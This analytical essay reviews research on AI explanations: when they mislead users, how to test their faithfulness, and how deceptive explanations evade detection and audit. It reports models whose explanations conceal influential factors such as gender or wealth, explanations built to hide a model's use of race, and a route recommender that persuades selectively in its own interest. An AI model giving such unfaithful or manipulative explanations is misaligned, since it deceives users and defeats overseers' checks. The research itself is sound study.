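An argument against an answer can expose a mistake without showing how the AI made it. In the science experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so neither argument was an account of R1's reasoning. Yet when the researchers asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer, 83.0% of responses to the single argument were "yes", compared with 72.4% for both arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for R1's own trace. The trace may not have been faithful either, but it at least came from the model that produced the answer.

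The opposing argument may have made people less inclined to accept an answer just because they found the explanation helpful. According to counts implied by the published percentages, people rejected 8 of 51 wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36 of 66 when they found both arguments helpful. However, participants judged each answer before rating its explanation, so some may have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

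The other experiments also used arguments from mixed sources. One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions, including plausible arguments for wrong choices, so these explanations couldn't have described how the AI chose its answers. In the hotel-review experiment, the dissenting explanation described the second model. The review highlights in Bansal and colleagues' experiment come closest to several explanations of one decision, because LIME produced both colours from the same model. Showing only the words that favoured the prediction could mislead people about the model by leaving out the words that counted against that prediction. But the researchers measured whether people classified the review correctly, not whether they understood what the model had used.

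Suppose again that the bank's model refuses the loan applicant because of her age. She reads one argument for the refusal, which cites her low savings, and one against it, which cites her steady income. She might correctly decide that the refusal was a mistake without learning that her age caused it.

An opposing argument could expose the unfaithful reason if it were aimed at the reason instead of the refusal. One such argument would be that the model still refuses her when her savings rise to $50,000, which the bank could check with a single query.

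In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the judge had to find out something about a model itself rather than about its answer. They trained two models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and the judge had to decide which kind it was looking at. The explanations listed between one and five features of the model's internal activity. One or two features didn't improve the judge's accuracy, but three raised it by 2 percentage points and five by 4. However, the judge was another language model standing in for a person, and all the features came from the same method, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit from comparing different kinds of explanation.

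## Inconsistencies in language-model explanations

An argument against an AI's answer gives readers two conflicting texts, but a single explanation from a language model can also contain two statements that can't both be true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, most explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction, and people accepted those answers more often than wrong answers with no explanation.

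The researchers use "explanation" to mean the details that a language model gives to support its answer. They don't assume that these details describe how the model arrived at that answer.

### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants thought aloud and could send as many messages as they liked, but couldn't search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in 9 of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants' average confidence in these wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for right answers they accepted.

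Participants then retried the questions with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right.

Some participants noticed contradictions. In one response, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also stated that both had hosted twice. Other contradictions appeared only across several responses. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year of Tesla's first car and later changed it to 2006. This person spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. People who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions.

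Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations gave at least a rough account of how it reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Others, who knew more about language models, firmly rejected this. One pointed out that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.

### Explanations and links to sources

For the main experiment, in August 2024, the researchers recruited 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The responses came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither. Each participant saw each of these four types once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

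The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last row gives d', calculated from the first two.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted when right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted when wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

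Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Adding links to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 percentage points without lowering acceptance of right ones. But people rejected wrong answers most often when they saw links without an explanation. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level when people saw only the answer.

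Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be due to differences between people who check sources and people who don't. The links were also better than those a language model might supply, since all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

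### What contradictions changed

The researchers compared every pair of statements within each explanation. They found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers:

- One answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
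- One claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- One claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then named the echidna as another.

| Wrong answer shown with | Times shown | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 616 | 73.2% |
| Consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% |
| Contradictory explanation | 155 | 69.7% |

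People accepted wrong answers significantly less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent (p = .002). Kim and colleagues also report less over-reliance with contradictory explanations than with no explanation, but the difference is only 3.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly −5 to 12, treating responses as independent). The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, without clearly making people more careful than the answer alone did.

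Nineteen participants mentioned contradictory responses when describing how they made their decisions, although nobody had asked them whether they noticed the contradictions. Each participant saw two explanations of wrong answers, so between 78 and 155 people saw at least one of the three contradictory explanations. If all 19 were in that group, 12% to 24% of the group reported noticing a contradiction. Others may have noticed without writing about it.

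This rate of noticing contradictions could explain the whole effect. Suppose that people who missed a contradiction accepted the answer 83.3% of the time, as they did with consistent explanations, and that everyone who noticed one rejected the answer. Acceptance would then fall to 69.7% if about 16% of people noticed. If half of those who noticed still accepted the answer, about 41% would have to notice for the same drop.

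The experiment can't confirm this account. The contradictions came from only three questions, and people may have been more likely to get those right anyway. The contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to answer correctly. Someone who skimmed the explanation about water and remembered the 83% for lungs could have picked "lungs" without noticing the contradiction.

### Consistent explanations of wrong answers

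Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed the first of these doubts by varying correctness and consistency separately. In August 2025, 604 people answered eight questions from the earlier experiment, again with prepared responses from Theta. Every response included an explanation, and none had links. The same question could come with a right or wrong answer and a consistent or contradictory explanation. For example, one contradictory response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

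| Theta's response | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 85.2% |
| Contradictory explanation | 62.3% |
| Right answer | 70.7% |
| Wrong answer | 79.7% |

Contradictions reduced agreement by about 23 points. Whether the answer was right had no significant effect (p = .056), and people agreed somewhat more often with wrong answers. This is understandable, since participants could compare two sentences without knowing the answers, which few of them would have known.

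Responding to contradictions helps only if they occur more often in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones. In the first experiment, someone who rejected every contradictory response would have caught a quarter of the explained wrong answers without rejecting any right ones. In the second, doing the same would have meant rejecting half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, which gives a d' of 0. Chen and colleagues' main analysis didn't test whether contradictions discouraged people from accepting right answers as much as wrong ones.

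It is unclear which experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers found no contradictions in 12 explanations of right answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The explanations of wrong answers were unusual because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A model asked to defend a claim it wouldn't otherwise make may include more facts that undermine the claim, although Kim and colleagues thought the responses were similar to those ChatGPT gives when asked the question normally.

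They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. If it had found every contradiction in their experiment, and people had rejected every answer with a highlighted explanation, people would still have accepted about 62% of the explained wrong answers, down from 80%, because nine of the 12 explanations contained no contradiction. The figure could be higher if people took the absence of highlighting as a sign that someone had checked the explanation.

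Telling people more about language models may not solve this problem either. In the 2025 experiment, one group first watched a video of about five minutes presenting language models as engineered machines. They agreed with only 57.1% of contradictory responses, and contradictions lowered their agreement significantly more than they did for people who had watched no video. But they still agreed with 87.3% of consistent responses.

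Comparing several responses to the same question could expose some errors that a single consistent explanation hides. Kim and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe inconsistencies between responses as another possible warning sign. Comparing responses helps only if the model's answers or reasons vary. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the explanations consistently left out an influential factor. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an old language model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned skills, personality and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Again, no explanation mentioned gender, so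 a recruiter could have read all 200 without finding the reason for the preference.

### Evidence beside the explanation

People can also check a consistent explanation against outside evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page, so people could read it without following a link. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could click to open the two documents the model had used. They had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

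One group got no further explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| | No explanation | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d' | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
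| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Adding an explanation to the evidence did not make people better at deciding when to use the AI's verdict. It didn't significantly increase over-reliance either, although people who had explanations were less likely to open all the documents. Some participants used the explanations as summaries and turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed incomplete or wrong. People who trusted the AI less were somewhat more likely to use the evidence (r = −0.29).

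Some participants compared the explanation with the documents and took a mismatch as a warning. One wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic". Such checking could make a second source of information useful. But the researchers didn't vary whether the explanations matched the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often people caught a mismatch.

The experiment also can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had access to it. Only three people never opened a document, whereas most participants in the 2024 experiment never followed a link. The evidence was easier to access this time, and the task may also have encouraged people to read it. In early trials, people had concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.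 Choosing "do more research" also let people avoid a mistake without deciding whether the claim was true.

Even a careful reader could check only part of these explanations. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false, and its explanation quoted a document stating that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A reader could check the quotation against the document.

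But every explanation of a verdict began with a statement that it listed the parts of the evidence with "the most impact" on that verdict. The researchers ensured this opening so that readers would know what the explanation was meant to explain. They had asked the model to justify its verdict from the evidence, which is different from measuring what influenced it. To check the claim about impact, someone would have to remove the sentence about good sites, run the model again and see whether its verdict or certainty changed.

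### Comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour

Matton and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. It compares the concepts that a model's explanations mention, such as a candidate's age or gender, with the concepts that change its answers. The method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and possible alternatives for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, and everything else the same.
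3. The researchers put the original question and each new version to the model 50 times, and measure how much its answers change.
4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer.
5. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two measurements across the concepts.

For step 3, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) for the original question and q(y) for the changed one, the divergence is

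D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)).

It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. In the nursing example, the chance of choosing the first candidate rose from 26% to 70% when the genders changed, so

D = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

When a concept has several alternatives, the method averages the divergences. By this measure, gender had an effect of 0.42 but appeared in 0% of explanations. If a model's explanations were faithful, concepts with large effects would appear in them often and concepts with little effect rarely, so the correlation between effect and frequency would be close to 1.

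One test question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the model had to say which man was "generally incompetent" or that it couldn't tell. The table shows each concept's effect and the proportion of explanations that presented it as an influence.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
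|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The actions were still ambiguous, so ambiguity can't have been the only reason for the original answer. The explanation was therefore misleading, even though the answer was sensible. The researchers think safety training had made the model avoid choosing when the question mentioned people's social position.

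The three pairs of figures for GPT-4o have a correlation of −0.50. Three concepts are too few for a reliable result, so the researchers used a statistical model that also draws on the other questions. This changed the correlation to −0.34, but the 90% interval is still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

GPT-3.5 scored much better, at 0.72, but its explanations also didn't mention that it was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich. Its score was high because its explanations reflected the influence of the other two concepts fairly accurately. The figures for wealth are therefore more useful than the overall score to a reader who wants to know whether wealth affected the answer.

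An explanation can also mislead by emphasising facts that had little effect on the answer. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations gave it as a reason. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor could confirm that the vital signs were correct and still be wrong about what had influenced the model.

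These results come from 30 questions in each of two datasets and from models that are now old. The second language model also made some mistakes when rewriting questions. More fundamentally, the method changes only one concept at a time. In the earlier example of an applicant whose income or guarantor alone was enough for approval, the method would measure an effect of zero for each concept, so an explanation that correctly named both would look unfaithful.

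### Using an explanation to predict other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* partly avoids this problem by comparing cases that can differ in two features at once. Other language models predict how a model will answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The study covered 18 recent models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers took the related cases from real datasets where they could, because changing one detail of a patient's record can produce a medically impossible patient.

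They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 80% to 84% (invented figures), the gain would be 0.04/0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The explanations therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but even the best ones left nearly two-thirds of the errors.

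Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predicting models. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was short, clear and free of contradictions, so someone reading only that explanation would have had no reason to think the pedestrians' gender mattered.

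The researchers think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information. Hidden social bias doesn't seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income data, misleading explanations were about 40% more common when the related case differed in education and about 25% more common when it differed in occupation, while sex, race and age made little difference. The bake-sale question came from a set designed to reveal social bias, which may be why bias is more prominent in the results from that set.

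Hase and Bansal's experiment with other kinds of explanation suggests that people may gain less from explanations than these language models did. People might overlook a detail that a language model would use, but they might also reject a misleading reason that all five models accepted.

### Showing people the result of a test

Researchers could use these methods to run a missing experiment, in which people judge explanations already checked for faithfulness. They could choose decisions where changing one concept clearly changes the answer, then collect some explanations that mention the concept and some that don't. Both kinds could be equally fluent and free of contradictions, so that participants couldn't use fluency or consistency to tell them apart. An explanation that omitted the concept would have a known fault, though one that mentioned it could still be unfaithful in other ways.

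This would take many runs of the model. A question with three concepts, each changed once and removed once, has seven versions including the original. At 50 responses per version, that is 350 responses for one question and 28,000 for 80. Researchers could run the model that many times, but someone with a single refusal letter couldn't. The labels would also need checking against cases with a planted cause, since Angdembay and colleagues found that one automatic score for faithfulness did worse than chance.

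The test results could also serve as a second explanation. A recruiter might read a written reason that mentions only skills and age, alongside a note that the model switched to the other candidate when the genders were swapped. The note is a counterfactual explanation, based on the model's behaviour instead of the reason it wrote. Both explanations address what influenced the choice, so they can conflict. An attribution method that deletes words and measures the change in output could also provide the second explanation, and Sun notes that such methods work without retraining the model.

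A second written explanation from another language model would probably be less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that a model's explanation of its own answer improved predictions more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. Another model might also give the same plausible reason and repeat the omission.

The display would have to include the right test. If it showed only what happened when the candidates' ages changed, the recruiter would learn nothing about gender. One solution is to always show the test of the concept with the largest effect. A faithful explanation should mention that concept, so omitting it would be a warning sign. If the designers showed a test only when it exposed an omission, people could flag every explanation that came with one and never compare the two.

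People would also have to notice the conflict and act on it. The fact-checking study suggests that they are more likely to read the result if it is on the same page. But in the 2024 experiment, participants accepted about 108 of the 155 wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, even though the contradiction was within a single paragraph.

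## Explanations made to deceive

In the earlier experiments, misleading explanations mostly came from random substitutions, weak methods or language models generating arguments for a wrong answer. Some were easy to doubt, such as a heat map that highlighted a wall. A company with something to hide could instead design an explanation to match what its readers expect.

### Rules that left out race

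Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked law students whether they would trust a model that advised judges on bail by predicting whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. First, 47 students marked which of the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and the features they most wanted the model to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

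The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored both of the features the students wanted. The model was a short list of rules, so people could read it directly. The researchers also produced three other lists of rules as explanations of the model, and each matched the model's predictions for 97% to 99% of the defendants in a test set.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of the four lists and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

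| Rules shown | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The paper's headline result, a 9.8-fold rise in trust, compares the last row with the first. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 9 people and 1 of 11, which gives that ratio. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 64. The size of the rise is therefore very uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

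The comparison group read the model's real rules. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) summarise the result as 9.8 times more trust than in "just the black-box AI", which sounds as if that group saw no explanation. No group judged the model without any rules, so the experiment can't show whether the misleading explanation raised trust above that level. A cleaner comparison is between the two explanations that included the jail and court record, where leaving out race and gender raised trust from 10% to 88%.

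A list of rules can leave out race and still match the decisions of a model that uses it, because other details about a defendant carry some of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features always have the same value. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone over 65, and the people over 65 in its records are exactly the people with pensions. The rule "refuse anyone with a pension" then matches every past decision but gives the wrong reason. The two rules would disagree only in an unusual case, such as a 70-year-old without a pension. Researchers call matching a model's decisions "fidelity", and it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to how the model decides.

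Such a case is easy to construct for the bail model. One example is a 25-year-old man with low wages, no children and no previous felony, who doesn't pay rent. By the model's own rules, he is risky if he is African American and not risky otherwise. The students probably inferred from the misleading rules that race played no part, and a counterfactual that changed only his race would contradict that. But nobody in the main experiment saw a second explanation.

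### Exploring several explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining students a program called MUSE, which let them explore different explanations of the same model. A user could ask how the model treated defendants of different races, for example, and get a set of rules organised by race. Only one of the six trusted the model.

Of the results on deliberate deception, this one bears most directly on whether several explanations help. One of the six people in this group trusted the model, compared with eight of the nine who read the most misleading rules. But with only six people, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to 64%, and the paper doesn't report assigning people to this group at random.

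The students also used the original version of MUSE, not the modified version that had produced the misleading rules, so they explored honest explanations and never had to work out which of two explanations was false. A single explanation that included race had already reduced trust to 10%, so one honest answer about race could have produced the whole effect. A fairer test would give everyone the misleading rules and then let half the group use MUSE.

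### Persuasion without false facts

An explanation can also deceive by being selective. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 people maps with several routes and the travel time for each. Participants chose a route, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI promoted a typically longer route that served its own interests, as if a shopkeeper had paid it to send drivers past the shop. The researchers wrote the recommendations in five styles.

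| Style of recommendation | How often people changed route |
|---|---|
| Long, general discussion of route planning | Over 43% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Formulas for calculating travel time | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| Table of routes ranked by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% |

The long discussion was entirely truthful, and the comparison with slower routes worked by leaving out the better ones. The map showed the travel times, so participants could have seen that better routes existed, but they often followed the recommendation anyway. Afterwards, 78% chose one of the two most persuasive AIs to install in their car.

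Masters and colleagues also report that 88% of participants changed route at least once, but this is a poor measure of how often a recommendation worked. Some people may have changed their minds for other reasons, which the study can't rule out because no group chose twice without a recommendation. The table of routes also had a clearer layout, so removing the explanation may not be the only reason for its low figure.

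People are less likely to catch a selective explanation when they can't judge whether the answer is right. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 participants used short lists of measurements to predict someone's risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time.

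One group also saw explanations based on real records. For example, one explanation for a low predicted risk of stroke was that 86% of people with similar values for the most influential features were at low risk. The percentage came from the data, but SAL3 hadn't used any features. When participants first disagreed with SAL3, an explanation roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). Among people with no confidence in their first answer, the estimated share who switched rose from about 71% to 87%. The group with explanations also reported more trust in SAL3.

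The program that wrote the explanations gave only one of two kinds for each prediction. If at least 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, it gave the actual percentage. Otherwise it gave a counterfactual, which didn't reveal how weak the support was. In the 12 cases that Sadeghi and colleagues list, a counterfactual came with four of the six wrong predictions and two of the six right ones. Someone who knew how the program chose could therefore have treated a counterfactual as a mild warning, though 12 hand-picked cases are too few to measure how reliable that warning is.

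Showing the weak percentage beside the counterfactual would have given everyone that warning. But it wouldn't have revealed that SAL3 was guessing, because both explanations came from the same records and neither described SAL3. Repeating the same case would reveal the guessing quickly, because a system that guesses afresh each time gives the same answer five times in a row only about 6% of the time.

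### What readers noticed and what software found

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested people and software. Their participants read film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative, with the supporting words highlighted. In the deceptive cases, the researchers reversed the classification and highlighted words that supported the new one. Participants rated how far they agreed with the classification from 1 to 5.

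The researchers excluded 60 of the 200 participants for answering too quickly or always giving the same answer. The remaining 140 gave truthful cases an average rating of 3.74 and deceptive ones 3.58. The difference was statistically significant (p = .008) but very small, and people leaned towards agreement in both. The network classified 87% of reviews correctly, so roughly 87% of the reversed classifications should have been wrong.

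Schneider and colleagues conclude that people can collectively detect deceptive explanations. But the researchers asked participants about the classification, which anyone could check by reading the review and ignoring the highlighting. No group saw the reversed classifications without highlighting, so we can't tell whether the explanations made the errors harder or easier to spot.

The software detected large deceptions better than small ones. One kind of detector, trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive output, was rarely more than 60% accurate when the researchers had altered the explanations only slightly, but over 90% accurate once the alterations passed a certain size. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

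Another detector needed no labelled examples. It trained 35 imitations of the suspect model on that model's decisions, explained the imitations with a trusted method, and checked whether the suspect model's explanations were outliers compared with theirs. This automates the process of getting many second explanations. The detector reliably caught even small omissions but missed small distortions of the scores.

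The researchers' formula for the expected squared gap between a distorted score and the imitations' average explains why:

(a − m)² + a²k²/3

Here a is the honest score, m is the imitations' average, and k is the largest proportion by which the score may be distorted. Suppose a is 0.5 and m is 0.4. The difference between them contributes 0.01. A distortion of up to 20% adds only about 0.003, while one of up to 80% adds about 0.053. Ordinary disagreement between honest explanations can therefore hide a small falsification.

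People can't detect some deceptions unless they know the subject. Schneider and colleagues describe a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match. Someone who doesn't know what either animal looks like will find nothing inconsistent. By contrast, a query that changes one feature can expose a false claim that the feature had no influence, as in the earlier refusal letter example. Existing records can replace the query only if they contain two cases that differ in just that feature.

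### When a second explanation exposes the first

Suppose a false explanation has a 0.3 probability of passing a check, such as a comparison with a second explanation. If two checks are independent, it passes both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both checks always miss the same false explanations, the probability is still 0.3, so the second check adds nothing. Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. For example, if a false explanation that has passed one check has a 0.8 probability of passing the other, it passes both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

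Checks also flag some faithful explanations by mistake. Suppose each of two checks wrongly flags 20% of them, and a reader rejects any explanation that either check flags.

| Checks used | False explanations caught | Faithful explanations flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Two, fully independent | 91% | 36% | 1.70 |
| Two that miss the same false explanations but raise separate false alarms | 70% | 36% | 0.88 |

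In the last row, a reader with two checks is worse than a reader with one check at telling false explanations from faithful ones. This could happen if a deceiver designed a false explanation to pass both checks while faithful explanations still disagreed for ordinary reasons.

Two explanation methods with different names can still have correlated errors. In the bail example, two lists of rules fitted to the same court records could both leave out race and still match the model, because other features in those records are correlated with race. A query that changes only the defendant's race doesn't depend on that correlation, so it can reveal that the model uses race. Using a well-known method doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* points out that researchers have shown that people can manipulate explanation methods into giving false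 accounts.

### When the provider chooses

A provider may not need to falsify anything to deceive people. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might challenge it. "Post-hoc" means that a separate method produces the explanation after the decision.

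They start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. As in the guarantor example, attributions depend on the method and the baseline, and the bank chooses both. It also chooses the model from many that are about equally accurate. The bank can therefore pick a defensible explanation that suits it, and the applicant has no principled way to show that a different explanation would have been more correct.

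Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods disagree, which lets the bank choose between different explanations. It can also choose between counterfactuals. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. If one involved a characteristic that the bank shouldn't have used and another involved income, the bank could send the truthful explanation about income instead of the other one.

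The choice of explanation method can also affect what people believe. In Labarta and colleagues' experiment, 139 people saw a picture, its correct label and one explanation, and guessed whether a hidden prediction was right. According to the published averages, they thought wrong predictions were right about 58% of the time with Grad-CAM and 22% with SHAP. They were also much more likely to recognise right predictions with Grad-CAM (78% compared with 34%). The image classifiers were old and nobody was trying to deceive the participants, but a company that wanted people to believe its model was right would have a reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

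Asking such a company for two explanations instead of one may achieve little. In the invented example above, a false explanation survived two independent checks only 9% of the time. Now suppose that the company privately runs ten independent checks and publishes two that the explanation passed. The probability that at least two of the ten let it through is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.85.

The checks are as good as before, but the reader sees only the ones the company selected. So agreement between two explanations is much weaker evidence when a company with a stake in the outcome chose them than when the reader picked them in advance.

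### An overseer who can query the model

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that an overseer, such as a regulator, could choose the explanation methods instead of the bank. She could choose them before seeing any results and run the model on her own cases. She could also require the bank to report the results of every check, including the unfavorable ones. She could refute a false claim about the model without finding the one true reason for a refusal.

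Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with query access can run powerful tests, but conclude that she should then ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. They also accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs them, not the bank. For someone who wants to compare several explanations, the difference between such tests and explanations is mostly in name, because a counterfactual that the examiner finds herself is still an explanation of the decision.

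Even a company's own explanations may save an auditor work. *XAudit* (2022) analyses an auditor who sends cases to a company, receives decisions with explanations, and wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature. It concludes that counterfactuals are extremely helpful. For example, suppose a linear model approves applicants when 3 × income + 4 × savings reaches a threshold. The nearest counterfactual, measured in a straight line, changes only income and savings, in the ratio 3 to 4. If the model also gave weight to a score for the applicant's neighbourhood, that score would change too. One counterfactual therefore reveals which features have weight, which is much more than a refusal alone reveals. However, this works only if the company supplies the nearest counterfactual. The auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual reverses the decision, but not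 that it is the nearest one.

The reply is much weaker for applicants who can only pool the letters they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one case. To test the rule, the auditor needs other cases in the same region, and if the regions are small, she may need an impractically large sample to find them.

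Suppose there are 20 independent features and each region covers the middle half of the population on every feature. A region then contains 0.5²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million. Among 10,000 pooled letters, a given region would almost never contain a second applicant. An overseer who could choose her own inputs could invent 30 applicants inside one region. If the bank's rule were wrong for 10% of that region, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

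Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users could never audit explanations of complicated models in this way, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They also stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, the bail rules matched the model for 98% of defendants and still concealed its use of race, so an overseer who only counted matches on existing records would have approved them.

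Query access has limits, because the overseer has to think of the right feature to change, and a model can depend on a combination of features that she never tries. She also needs to know that the bank is answering her queries with the model it uses on real applicants. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* also raises this question of good faith. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself, which would make it harder to substitute a different one.

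Even full access wouldn't settle every dispute. Bordt and colleagues are right that two reasonable attributions can differ without either being wrong. The overseer therefore can't prove that income was 40% of the reason for a refusal unless she and the bank have agreed on how to measure income's share.
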